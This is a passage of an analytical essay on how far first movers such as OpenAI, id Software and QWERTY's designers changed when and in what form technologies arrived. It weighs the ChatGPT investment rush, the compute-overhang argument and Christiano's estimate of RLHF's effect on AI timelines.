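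The column on independence matters as much as the gaps. AlexNet's makers cited Cireşan's work, so they might have needed more than 16 months without it. The ResNet paper described highway networks as concurrent work. The two attention papers appeared seven weeks apart, which is too short a gap for DeepMind to have started in response. But both teams could draw on a 2013 program that used a simpler form of attention to generate handwriting. Alex Graves, who wrote it, also worked on the DeepMind system.

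How we define the invention matters here too. Cireşan's team in Switzerland had fast image networks first, but AlexNet entered ImageNet, a contest with over a million training photographs, and beat every other entry by a wide margin. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, attributes the victory to using more data and computing power than anyone had before. Without AlexNet the method would still have existed, but most researchers might have taken another year or two to notice it.

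Some of these ideas also had much older precursors. Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Deep Learning* (2019) that his laboratory in Munich published many of the ideas behind the later boom within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. One of its 1991 systems is mathematically close to a simplified transformer. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the argument, but the resemblance is real. The system did not make useful transformers arrive 26 years earlier, because nobody in 1991 had the computing power to make one worthwhile. This fits Carmack's hunch that some research from the 1970s to the 1990s failed only because researchers were using one-megahertz computers.

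### OpenAI's bet on scale

GPT-3 is a harder case for the inevitability view than GPT-4, because nobody built it for almost three years after the main parts existed. Training it would have taken a single Nvidia V100 chip about 355 years, so a thousand of them, costing around $10 million, could have done it in about 130 days. Nvidia began selling the V100 in 2017, the year Google published the transformer. Google had the design, the money and its own chips, but its largest published language model before GPT-3 had 11 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

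The missing element was the belief that a much larger model would be much better. Researchers at Baidu reported in December 2017 that a network's errors fall predictably as it receives more data, in language as well as in images and speech. OpenAI published more detailed measurements in January 2020 and used such results to justify spending on ever larger models. Jack Clark, who joined OpenAI soon after its founding, remembers watching the company apply more and more computation to its problems.

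Even after GPT-3, rivals did not spend as much as some people expected. In July 2020, Slashdot's *Are we in an AI overhang* reprinted an estimate that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, which was insignificant for the largest technology companies. The piece predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Google's PaLM appeared almost two years after GPT-3 and used about eight times as much computing power. OpenAI's own GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

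In a later essay, from 2026, Amodei recalls that he and others could see where the exponential trend was heading, while people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. This is in tension with his claim that AI almost emerges by itself. Even if a method is simple, very few people may be willing to pay for what it requires. As with Bitcoin, the idea looked unpromising to most of the people who could have carried it out.

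Rivals, however, were already making their models larger. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and six months later Microsoft announced one about twice that size, with 17 billion. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in about October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two models. Both companies had also seen GPT-2, so it applies only to a world in which OpenAI didn't build GPT-3, not one in which OpenAI never existed.

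If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers who believed in scale would have worked somewhere else. Amodei came from Google Brain, which had more chips, but he would still have had to persuade Google to devote a large share of them to one model. A delay of one to three years for a model like GPT-3 seems reasonable, with the longer end more likely if we also assume GPT-2 was never built.

### Whether a few choices brought AI decades closer

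Drago thinks such choices mattered far more than this. He points out that Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, that donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. In his view, these choices brought general AI decades closer, and he notes that experts' estimates of the remaining time have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

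The shorter estimates are weak evidence that the arrival date of general AI has moved. An expert who used to expect it in fifty years and now expects it in five may only have learned that the problem was easier than it looked.

According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, without the transformer or anything as good, developers would have needed 77 times as much computing power to get the same results at the scale of 2017, and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023. If they had relied only on chips that double in speed every two years, they would have waited 12 to 17 years for that much. But developers also increased their spending, and the computing power behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the wait would have been three to four years.

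Even three years is probably too long, because others were also looking for a design that would keep graphics chips busy. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook published a translation program that used a different design but also avoided reading one word at a time. By late 2023, improved descendants of the older designs could match transformers of moderate size, though their inventors had the transformer to learn from.

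The invention of the transformer mattered more than Google's decision to publish it. All eight researchers who wrote the paper later left Google, though one returned, and they could have taken the idea with them. OpenAI's funding was smaller than Drago suggests. Donors pledged a billion dollars but gave the non-profit only about $130 million.

Adding the transformer's three or four years to GPT-3's one to three gives a delay of four to seven years, though the two overlap because the transformer made GPT-3 affordable. A delay of decades would require spending on chips to have stayed low for a long time without these successes. That is not absurd, since ChatGPT's release did push rivals to spend much more, but it assumes that no other laboratory would have produced anything that excited investors.

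### How far behind the other laboratories are

Other laboratories took one to two years to match GPT-3. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of similar size after 11 and 12 months, and Meta released one to researchers after two years. Release dates can make a laboratory look much further behind than it is. DeepMind published a larger model, Gopher, in December 2021, but had reportedly finished training it about a year earlier.

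The lag was shorter for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that longer thinking gave better answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well and which anyone could download. DeepSeek was building on its own earlier work, having published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics seven months before o1 appeared.

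By the autumn of 2026 the leading American companies were close together. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* gives scores on the Vals benchmark, which combines tasks in finance, coding, law and tax:

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.90% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.97% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 63.13% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.16% |
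| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 54.95% |

Such a table shows gaps in points, which do not convert neatly into months and may not reflect ordinary use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi considers Argon a substantial advance for Google but is not tempted to use it over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind, though the size of the lag depends on the test. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models lost tens of per cent of their scores overnight in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, made its main index stricter. The new index relies heavily on secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models. The Chinese models had not changed, so the lag would have been much shorter on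 the old index than on the new one.

Smaller developers may not always follow this quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* models how developers with modest budgets catch up as chips and methods improve for everyone. According to the paper, leaders could slow this down by keeping their best innovations secret, but smaller developers should still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

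All of these lags show how long copying took, since OpenAI's rivals had read about GPT-3 and DeepSeek could use o1. Amodei expects that if one company dropped out, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. The lags support this only if the company drops out late, after the others have seen what works.

A rival can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, improving six smaller ones with about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had helped to answer. The developer of the weaker model avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger one.

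OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models too. If distillation explains most of why Chinese developers are only a few months behind, they would have reached the same level much later without the American models. But DeepSeek worked on reinforcement learning before o1, which is some evidence that it could have made progress on its own.

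## What a first mover changes besides the date

A company that catches up by copying the leader also copies many of its choices. Google and Anthropic responded to ChatGPT with their own general-purpose chat assistants, although they could have put the same models into search engines or writing tools first. So even when a technology was certain to arrive soon, its first maker may influence the form it takes, what other people build on it and how much they invest in it.

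### The kind of 3D game people got

Carmack said 3D "might have trended differently" without id. The main reason to take this seriously is that a hit game gives other developers a pattern to follow. id's own pattern came from its 2D games. Carmack explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that *Hovertank*, *Catacomb 3-D* and *Wolfenstein* reused much of the character behaviour code from *Catacomb*, an earlier game seen from above. id changed little except the viewpoint, but when a wall vanished in *Catacomb 3-D* and revealed a monster, the artist who had drawn the monster practically fell out of his chair. *Wolfenstein* also kept the arcade custom of giving players three lives, which had helped arcade owners collect coins, and id dropped the custom in *Doom*.

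The rest of the industry wasn't obviously heading that way. *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 1* reports that in the early 1990s many people expected the future to be "interactive movies" made from clips of real actors. *Myst*, which came out three months before *Doom*, sold at least six million copies. It let players explore a beautiful 3D world, but they jumped between still pictures that powerful computers had drawn in advance. Neurath's studio was making slower, more complex games that drew their worlds in real time, so PC owners had a choice of several forms of 3D.

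The sales of the imitators suggest that players, as well as id, decided which form won. Apart from *Myst*'s sequel, only one game in *Myst*'s style ever sold more than half a million copies, and it shared a name and a setting with the film *Titanic*. Several of *Doom*'s imitators were big hits. People had also been paying for fast 3D action in arcades since *Battlezone*, which Carmack had seen there. The PlayStation would have brought such games into homes without id, though many of its early hits were about driving or fighting. id's influence was probably narrower than Carmack's remark suggests. id made the view along the barrel of a gun standard in PC action games.

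The rendering method was less inevitable than the genre. Ken Silverman's Build engine, which ran *Duke Nukem 3D*, calculated what the player could see without binary space partitioning, and the result still felt much like *Doom*. The id programmer Brian Hook told St. John (1998), in *Ad Hoc Evangelist*, that *Duke Nukem 3D* and *Dark Forces* were phenomenal games that had less impact than *Doom* because they "weren't first out the gate". They may have had less influence, but *Duke Nukem 3D* was by some reports the best-selling computer game of 1996.

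### Free episodes, player-made levels and open code

A developer who lets strangers build on a product gains allies that a later rival has to win over. id started by releasing its games as shareware, which let players copy the first episode freely and pay for the rest. Scott Miller of the publisher Apogee had pioneered this way of selling games, and he recruited id's founders while they were working for a disk magazine. Shareware let them avoid the big publishers, nearly all of which had turned down *Ultima Underworld*. Miller may have been harder to replace here than anyone at id.

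Players who made levels for *Wolfenstein* had to overwrite the game's own files. *Doom* could load an extra file without changing the originals, so players could swap levels easily. Carmack thinks the flexibility of the levels mattered too. Players soon ran out of interesting ways to arrange *Wolfenstein*'s big square blocks, but three decades later they are still finding new ways to use *Doom*'s slanted walls and varying heights. *Quake* also let players rewrite the game's rules in its own programming language.

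Some of this influence was unplanned. The trade magazine MCV reports that Carmack never wanted to license id's engines to other companies. Developers kept pestering id, which named ridiculous terms and was surprised when some developers accepted. Valve built *Half-Life* (1998) on a heavily altered *Quake* engine. Two players then turned *Half-Life* into *Counter-Strike*, which became one of the most popular shooters.

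id published *Doom*'s source code in December 1997, at first for non-commercial use only. Volunteers have since moved the game to almost every kind of device with a screen. But the code was four years old by then, and *Quake* had made it technically obsolete, so its release did more to preserve *Doom* than to speed up id's rivals.

### Carmack against Direct3D

In 1996 several companies were selling 3D graphics cards for the PC, and a game written for one would not work on another. Developers needed a standard set of commands that every card supported, and there were two candidates. Silicon Graphics had created OpenGL for expensive workstations, and Microsoft was promoting its own Direct3D for games.

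Carmack (1996) wrote in his public work log, *plan 1996*, that he enjoyed converting *Quake* to OpenGL, then began a Direct3D version and gave up. He said he was taking "a little stand in my little corner of the world". He expected the two to differ in speed by less than 10 per cent, but objected that Direct3D made programmers pack their shapes and commands into a block of memory before the card would draw anything, so that one line of OpenGL could become half a page.

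That corner was larger than he made it sound, because every card maker wanted its cards to run *Quake*. 3dfx, which made the Voodoo cards, wrote a cut-down OpenGL driver for it. Dozens of other game developers joined Carmack in asking Microsoft to support OpenGL on Windows 95. Their organiser later conceded in *Developer Power and the U Word* that Microsoft had not done so, and Maher's *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 3* says Direct3D largely won among game developers.

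Carmack may still have improved the winning standard, Direct3D. In 1997 Microsoft added a simpler way to issue drawing commands, and Carmack admitted in the interview with St. John that Direct3D with this addition "doesn't suck". He also argued that even a failed campaign would have forced Microsoft to look at problems it would otherwise have ignored. A forum contributor, dorbie (2003), gives him more credit in *Id Software*, arguing that without his stand cheap PC cards would probably not have had excellent OpenGL support. *Quake* did give card makers a reason to write OpenGL drivers. But engineers and film studios also used OpenGL, and neither Apple nor Linux could rely on a Microsoft standard, so OpenGL would probably have survived without him.

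### From *Quake* to the chips used for AI

In a popular story about the origins of modern AI, *Quake* persuaded players to buy graphics cards, the cards' makers grew rich and improved them, and researchers found that the improved chips could train neural networks. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* calls the graphics card "all but inevitable" but argues that only the most popular PC game of the time could have made it a mass product.

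A Voodoo card made *Quake* look much better and raised its speed on a 200 MHz Pentium from 41 to 70 frames per second. But Rendition's first cards went on sale in June 1996, the month *Quake* came out, so the chip makers had started work before the game's release. Maher's history credits *Tomb Raider* with the Voodoo's breakthrough. Its makers released a version for the card in November 1996, two months before id released one of *Quake*.

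Cheaper memory also mattered. The Voodoo needed four megabytes, and the price of the cards fell from $300 to under $200 when new factories in East Asia made memory cheaper. 3dfx had earlier planned to charge $400, and id had told the company it was "not relevant" at that price. Carmack later doubted that 3dfx would have survived without the price drop. *Quake* therefore probably brought mass sales of 3D cards forward by months rather than years.

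The later steps depended on games in general more than on *Quake*. Chip makers let programmers write small programs that ran for every pixel, so that games could draw more realistic surfaces. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) describe how scientists used these chips by writing their calculations as graphics operations. Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, designed a language that let people run such calculations without expertise in graphics, and in 2005 he joined Nvidia to start CUDA, its system for general computing on graphics chips. He told Tom's Hardware in *Exclusive Interview* that he was drawn to a processor that was in everyone's PC and was improving far faster than the main processor. At Stanford, Buck had reportedly chained 32 Nvidia cards together to play *Quake* on a wall of projectors.

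According to Jon Peddie Research's *Part III*, a small but growing number of researchers trained neural networks with CUDA between 2006 and 2012, when the ImageNet contest made the rest of the field notice. Without a mass market for games, cheap chips that could do this would probably have arrived years later. Without id, players would still have bought 3D consoles and *Tomb Raider*, and Nvidia would still have had to decide to make its chips useful to scientists.

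### How an early lead becomes permanent

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Economists call this increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges: a railway benefits more from a track width that its connecting lines also use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that increasing returns can let small accidents determine which of two technologies everyone ends up using.

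Suppose half of all customers prefer product A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each customer values the preferred product at 10 points and the other at 5. Every existing user of A adds 2 points to A's value for the next customer, and every existing user of B adds 3 points to B's, so B is better in the long run.

If the first three customers all happen to prefer A, a fourth who prefers B will still choose A, because A is now worth 5 + (3 × 2) = 11 points to them and B is worth 10. Everyone afterwards will choose A too. Over all possible orders of arrival, A wins about 27 per cent of the time even though it is the worse product. If A gets three customers before B goes on sale, it always wins.

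In this example, B's maker could rescue the better product by giving away a few copies at the start. In practice, owners often do something similar with low introductory prices or free trials. Lock-in is therefore more likely when nobody owns the better technology, or when its owner cannot afford to wait for customers.

The economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes and his partners settled on something close to the present layout in the 1870s. Touch typing then made it hard to replace, because typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the layout that typists knew. David thought the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was better, and cited US Navy experiments in which retrained typists recovered the cost of their training within ten days.

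Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in a series of articles, which Lewin reviews in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, was probably involved in them. In a 1956 government test, retrained typists needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed, and then improved less than QWERTY typists who received the same extra training. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have found in 1873.

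Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of people staying with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck with one lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a few people in a laboratory can switch together much more easily than millions of typists can.

The critics have probably shown that QWERTY is not much slower than Dvorak. Sholes may still have mattered, because an early mover can fix the form of a technology without making it worse. If the two layouts are about equally good, there is even less reason to think a different inventor would have chosen QWERTY, yet people still type on a pattern of keys from the 1870s.

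Computer hardware can also favour one research idea over another. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors are slow at the large matrix multiplications they need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same job on a few machines with graphics chips.

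Chipmakers then designed hardware to suit the methods that had succeeded. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, according to Hooker, so designers prefer to build for methods they expect to last. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

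*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips designed for transformers might lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. That example looks weaker now, because companies have built diffusion models that write very quickly on existing chips.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Historians can observe only one outcome, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

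Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first of two experiments the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded came first.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was also less predictable, since a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Ranking the songs by popularity strengthened both effects. Watts recalled in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Quality still affected success, since the best songs rarely did badly and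 the worst rarely did well.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, though the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. Salganik and Watts (2009) also got results similar to the original experiment's with a very different group of participants.

These experiments are the best controlled tests of whether the same starting conditions lead to the same hits, and the hits clearly differed. They probably understate the power of early luck in technology, because nobody gained anything by choosing the same song as other people. All the songs also came out at the same time, so the experiments tested the effect of lucky early downloads rather than a head start.

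### ChatGPT and the money that followed

By showing that something works, a first mover can persuade rivals that it is worth paying for. Suppose a project would cost $1 billion and earn $5 billion if it succeeded. A company that gives it a 10 per cent chance should not fund it, since the expected earnings are only $500 million. If a competitor's success raises that chance to 50 per cent, the company should go ahead.

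When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the technology was not very new. Developers had been paying to use similar models for months, and the start-up Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public in September. Google had announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared damaging its reputation. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company didn't want to speed up the field.

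ChatGPT had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million within about two months. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, opened it to the public in March and combined its two main AI laboratories in April. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to $25 billion in 2023, even though total private investment in AI fell.

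Some of that money was coming anyway. Microsoft was already negotiating a large new investment in OpenAI in October 2022, and two other generative AI companies each raised more than $100 million that month. But companies had responded much more slowly to GPT-3, which had already convinced many experts that large language models worked. ChatGPT then gave investors evidence that huge numbers of people wanted to use these models.

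It is harder to show that the release sped up the technology itself. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so ChatGPT's success cannot have hastened it. The computing power used to train notable models also kept growing about fourfold a year, as it had before. But ChatGPT may still have had a large effect, because that growth might have slowed without it. Two more years at the same rate multiply the computing power by 16, which turns a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars into one costing billions, even after allowing for better chips. Few companies would have paid that much for a product with no proven customers.

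The research group Epoch AI later found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as they had in the two years before. The new money probably helped, but the first reasoning models also appeared that year, and nobody has separated the two effects.

The best argument against giving ChatGPT much credit is that something else would soon have caused the same rush. OpenAI's executives reportedly hurried it out because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If they had waited for GPT-4, the rush would probably have started in March 2023, less than four months after it actually did. If OpenAI had kept all its chatbots private, the delay could have been a year or more, because Google and Anthropic had reasons for caution that weakened once another company had released a chatbot.

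### When the date and the form come apart

A first mover may bring an invention forward only slightly, even when the next developer would have made quite different choices. How much the first mover changes the invention's form depends on how different the next developer's version would have been and how hard it is for people to switch later.

In the example with products A and B, suppose A goes on sale a week before B and gets its three customers in that week. If A's maker had never existed, customers would have waited only a week longer, but all of them would have ended up with B.

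The first mover on a mathematical method may change little besides the date. If IBM had published differential cryptanalysis in 1974, other cryptographers would have had it more than a decade earlier, but in much the same form. Anyone who studies how differences pass through a cipher has to follow the same mathematics.

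## What an earlier date is worth

An invention that arrives early, in the form it would have taken anyway, helps people during the extra time and changes little afterwards. If it provides a constant benefit B per year and its first maker brings it forward by d years, the total gain is B × d.

Suppose a new blood test saves 1,000 lives a year, and one laboratory introduces it 18 months before anyone else would have. Over the next fifty years the test saves 50,000 lives. A rival's version would have saved 48,500 of those people, so the laboratory's own contribution is the 1,500 who could not have waited for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

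The formula also works for inventions that spread slowly. If the test saves 100 lives in its first year, 200 in its second and so on up to 1,000, starting a year earlier saves an extra 100 lives in each of ten years, again 1,000 in total. But d has to measure how much earlier people use the invention. Gallager's error-correcting codes, for example, brought almost no benefit in their first three decades.

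### When later inventions move too

The gain is larger if other inventions build on the first. If five more tests depend on the blood test, and each also saves 1,000 lives a year, having all six 18 months earlier saves 9,000 lives. A later invention arrives the full 18 months earlier only if nothing else was holding it up. If Diffie and Hellman had published earlier, RSA would probably have come earlier too, but commercial products would still have needed faster computers. It is therefore safer to estimate how much earlier each later invention would have arrived, then add up the gains.

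In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to all of human progress. He imagines a curve of the value humanity produces each year, however we measure it. The area under the curve is the value of the entire future. An advancement moves the rest of the curve earlier by a fixed time. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101.

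If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, an advancement of one year replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level. Its value is roughly the final yearly value minus today's, multiplied by the length of the advancement. But if some future invention is going to destroy humanity, the advancement also brings that invention a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level.

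Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left and produces 100 units of value a year now, 300 a year at the end, and 200 a year on average.

| Change | Fixed end date | End date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +200 | −100 |
| Permanent speed-up of 1 per cent | +990 | −1,980 |

If humanity had 10,000 years left, the figures for the speed-up would be ten times as large, while those for the advancement would stay the same. Speed-ups therefore look far more important, but Ord warns that many of them would have happened anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably gave humanity only an advancement. The phonetic alphabet, which Ord says people invented only once, is a better candidate for a real speed-up.

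The same warning applies to any tool that makes research faster. If a tool speeds up all research by 1 per cent, and somebody else would have made it five years later, the first maker brings everything afterwards forward by 1 per cent of five years, or about 18 days, and that lead never grows. Even 18 days would be remarkable for one developer, because Ord thinks advancing all progress by a year could take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

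In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that general progress is worth speeding up. He suggests learning more about how progress affects that end, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. His model may overstate the harm when progress also brings the end date forward. If every year carries some risk of disaster from other causes, advancing progress by a year also avoids a year of that risk.

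### How a race can use up the gain

Even a harmless invention can come too early, because developing it costs money. The economist Yoram Barzel showed in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) how competition can cause this.

Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop whenever a company does it, and the money could otherwise earn 10 per cent a year. The product would bring in $5 million a year today, and this income will grow by 5 per cent a year with the market. Developing it now instead of next year gains $5 million in income but loses $10 million in interest. The best time to develop it is when the yearly income would reach $10 million, in about 14 years.

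A company without rivals would wait. But if the first company to finish gets the whole market for good, a company that plans to move in year 14 has to worry that a rival will move in year 13, and that rival has the same worry about year 12. They keep choosing earlier dates as long as any profit remains. In this example, they end up developing the product today, when the future income is worth exactly the $100 million it costs. Waiting would have produced a profit worth about $25 million in today's money, but the race eliminates that profit.

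The result depends on the winner keeping the whole benefit. If customers get half of it, the race ends when the total benefit reaches $10 million a year, which happens to be the best date. If customers get three quarters, the product comes about 14 years too late. Customers usually get a large share, so products probably come too early less often than Barzel's model suggests. Coming too early is a more serious problem when the invention harms people who are neither its makers nor its customers, because a racing company has no financial reason to count that harm.

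### When an earlier date costs more than it brings

Some technologies are dangerous mainly because people are not ready for them. If such a technology arrives d years earlier, people get d more years of benefit but d fewer years to prepare.

About 60 million people die each year. If general AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 6 million people, or about 0.07 per cent of the world's population. By this rough comparison, which counts only people alive today, bringing AI forward by a year would be worth it if that raised the chance of everyone dying by less than 0.07 percentage points. If AI prevented half of all deaths, the limit would be about 0.37 points.

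Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has reason to take the larger benefit seriously. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also believes even "an extra year or two" spent on making AI safe, before it reaches critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk were 5 per cent and a year's work cut it by a tenth, the reduction would be half a percentage point, more than either limit. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. The case would weaken if less careful developers used the year to catch up, or if researchers could learn little until they had more advanced systems to study.

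### The overhang argument

OpenAI used the last of these doubts as part of its case for moving quickly. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argues that a gradual transition to general AI, meaning systems generally smarter than humans, is safer than a sudden one. OpenAI also said that many of its staff thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where takeoff is the progress from the first general AI to much more powerful successors. Readers discussed that sentence on the forum LessWrong, in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

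OpenAI's reason was that starting sooner leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. The blogger Scott Alexander spelled out a likely version of the argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy improvements in methods, and further progress will have to wait for more chips. Building those takes time and a lot of money, and other people can see it happening. If researchers hold back, the first AI that is slightly cleverer than people might find the easy improvements itself and become vastly cleverer on the chips it already has.

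Cheaper chips would add to the effect. Suppose the first general AI needs $1 billion worth of chips at today's prices, and everyone stops working on AI for ten years while chip prices halve every two years. The same chips would then cost about $31 million, and a company with $1 billion could run 32 copies of the system at once.

This example assumes that chips would keep improving at the same rate without AI companies' money, which is unlikely. A general slowdown would therefore mean fewer chips as well as a delay in using them. A ban on large training runs alone fits the argument better, since people would still buy chips to run existing models. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that such a ban would add directly to the overhang.

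Another difficulty, raised by a LessWrong commenter, is that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on AI. A very early general AI would therefore have arrived with plenty of room for sudden growth. Investors may limit that growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a sudden thousandfold increase as highly unlikely, since one expansion of an xAI data centre had already cost nearly $10 billion in hardware and nobody knows what returns to expect. But investors' caution would not stop a developer from using chips it already owns.

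*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of extinction from AI, argues that an overhang may be unavoidable because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. When training ends, the developer has enough chips to run a great many copies. The page also argues that small improvements can have sudden effects. For example, human intelligence developed gradually from that of other apes, but much too fast for other animals to adapt.

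OpenAI's conduct made people doubt its sincerity. A year after the post, Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion to make AI chips, 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* called this hard to reconcile with worrying about an overhang. That criticism was fair, but OpenAI's argument about the overhang could still be right.

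Alexander objected that moving fast now would do certain harm for only a possible benefit. Suppose it brings general AI ten years closer but stretches the most dangerous period from six months to two years. This is worthwhile only if each extra month in that period is worth almost seven ordinary months. That could be true, because researchers would have the dangerous systems to study. But the companies would also have to use that time for safety work instead of releasing lucrative products. Alexander doubted that they would, and the safety researchers he spoke to said existing models already gave them more than enough to do.

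### Christiano's few days

Most AI researchers have to judge a much smaller date shift than OpenAI's. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. He did this at OpenAI to prepare for harder safety problems, but the method also made chatbots more useful, which gave companies a reason to invest in them.

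In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also expected later events to cancel most of any delay people achieved by avoiding such research. If chatbots had stayed clumsy, investors would have underestimated AI for longer, then spent faster once they noticed. If this catch-up cancelled four fifths of a five-day delay, one day would remain. This is a form of the overhang argument, and it also implies that later progress would be more abrupt. Christiano gave no evidence for the size of the effect, so "most" is only his judgement.

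Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the guess was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well. He thought ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and because they had not realised how good language models already were, which they would have learned from GPT-4 anyway.

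Their views were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that such an increase would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. This is plausible, since 2 to 5 per cent of a year is 7 to 18 days. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was nearer 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go to companies working directly on general AI and to draw more of them into a race.

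Christiano had also objected that if every event mattered as much as Habryka claimed, the effects would add up to far more than AI investment could have varied. He later corrected himself. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, many of the effects cancel out, and the total typically varies by about $100 billion. Many people can therefore each make a sizeable difference without double-counting.

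Another commenter argued that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and that otherwise it had done harm. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", which is the best reply to anyone who thinks inevitability settles the question. But timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits, so his case depends on safety researchers gaining more from having RLHF early than they lost by having less time.

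### What has happened since

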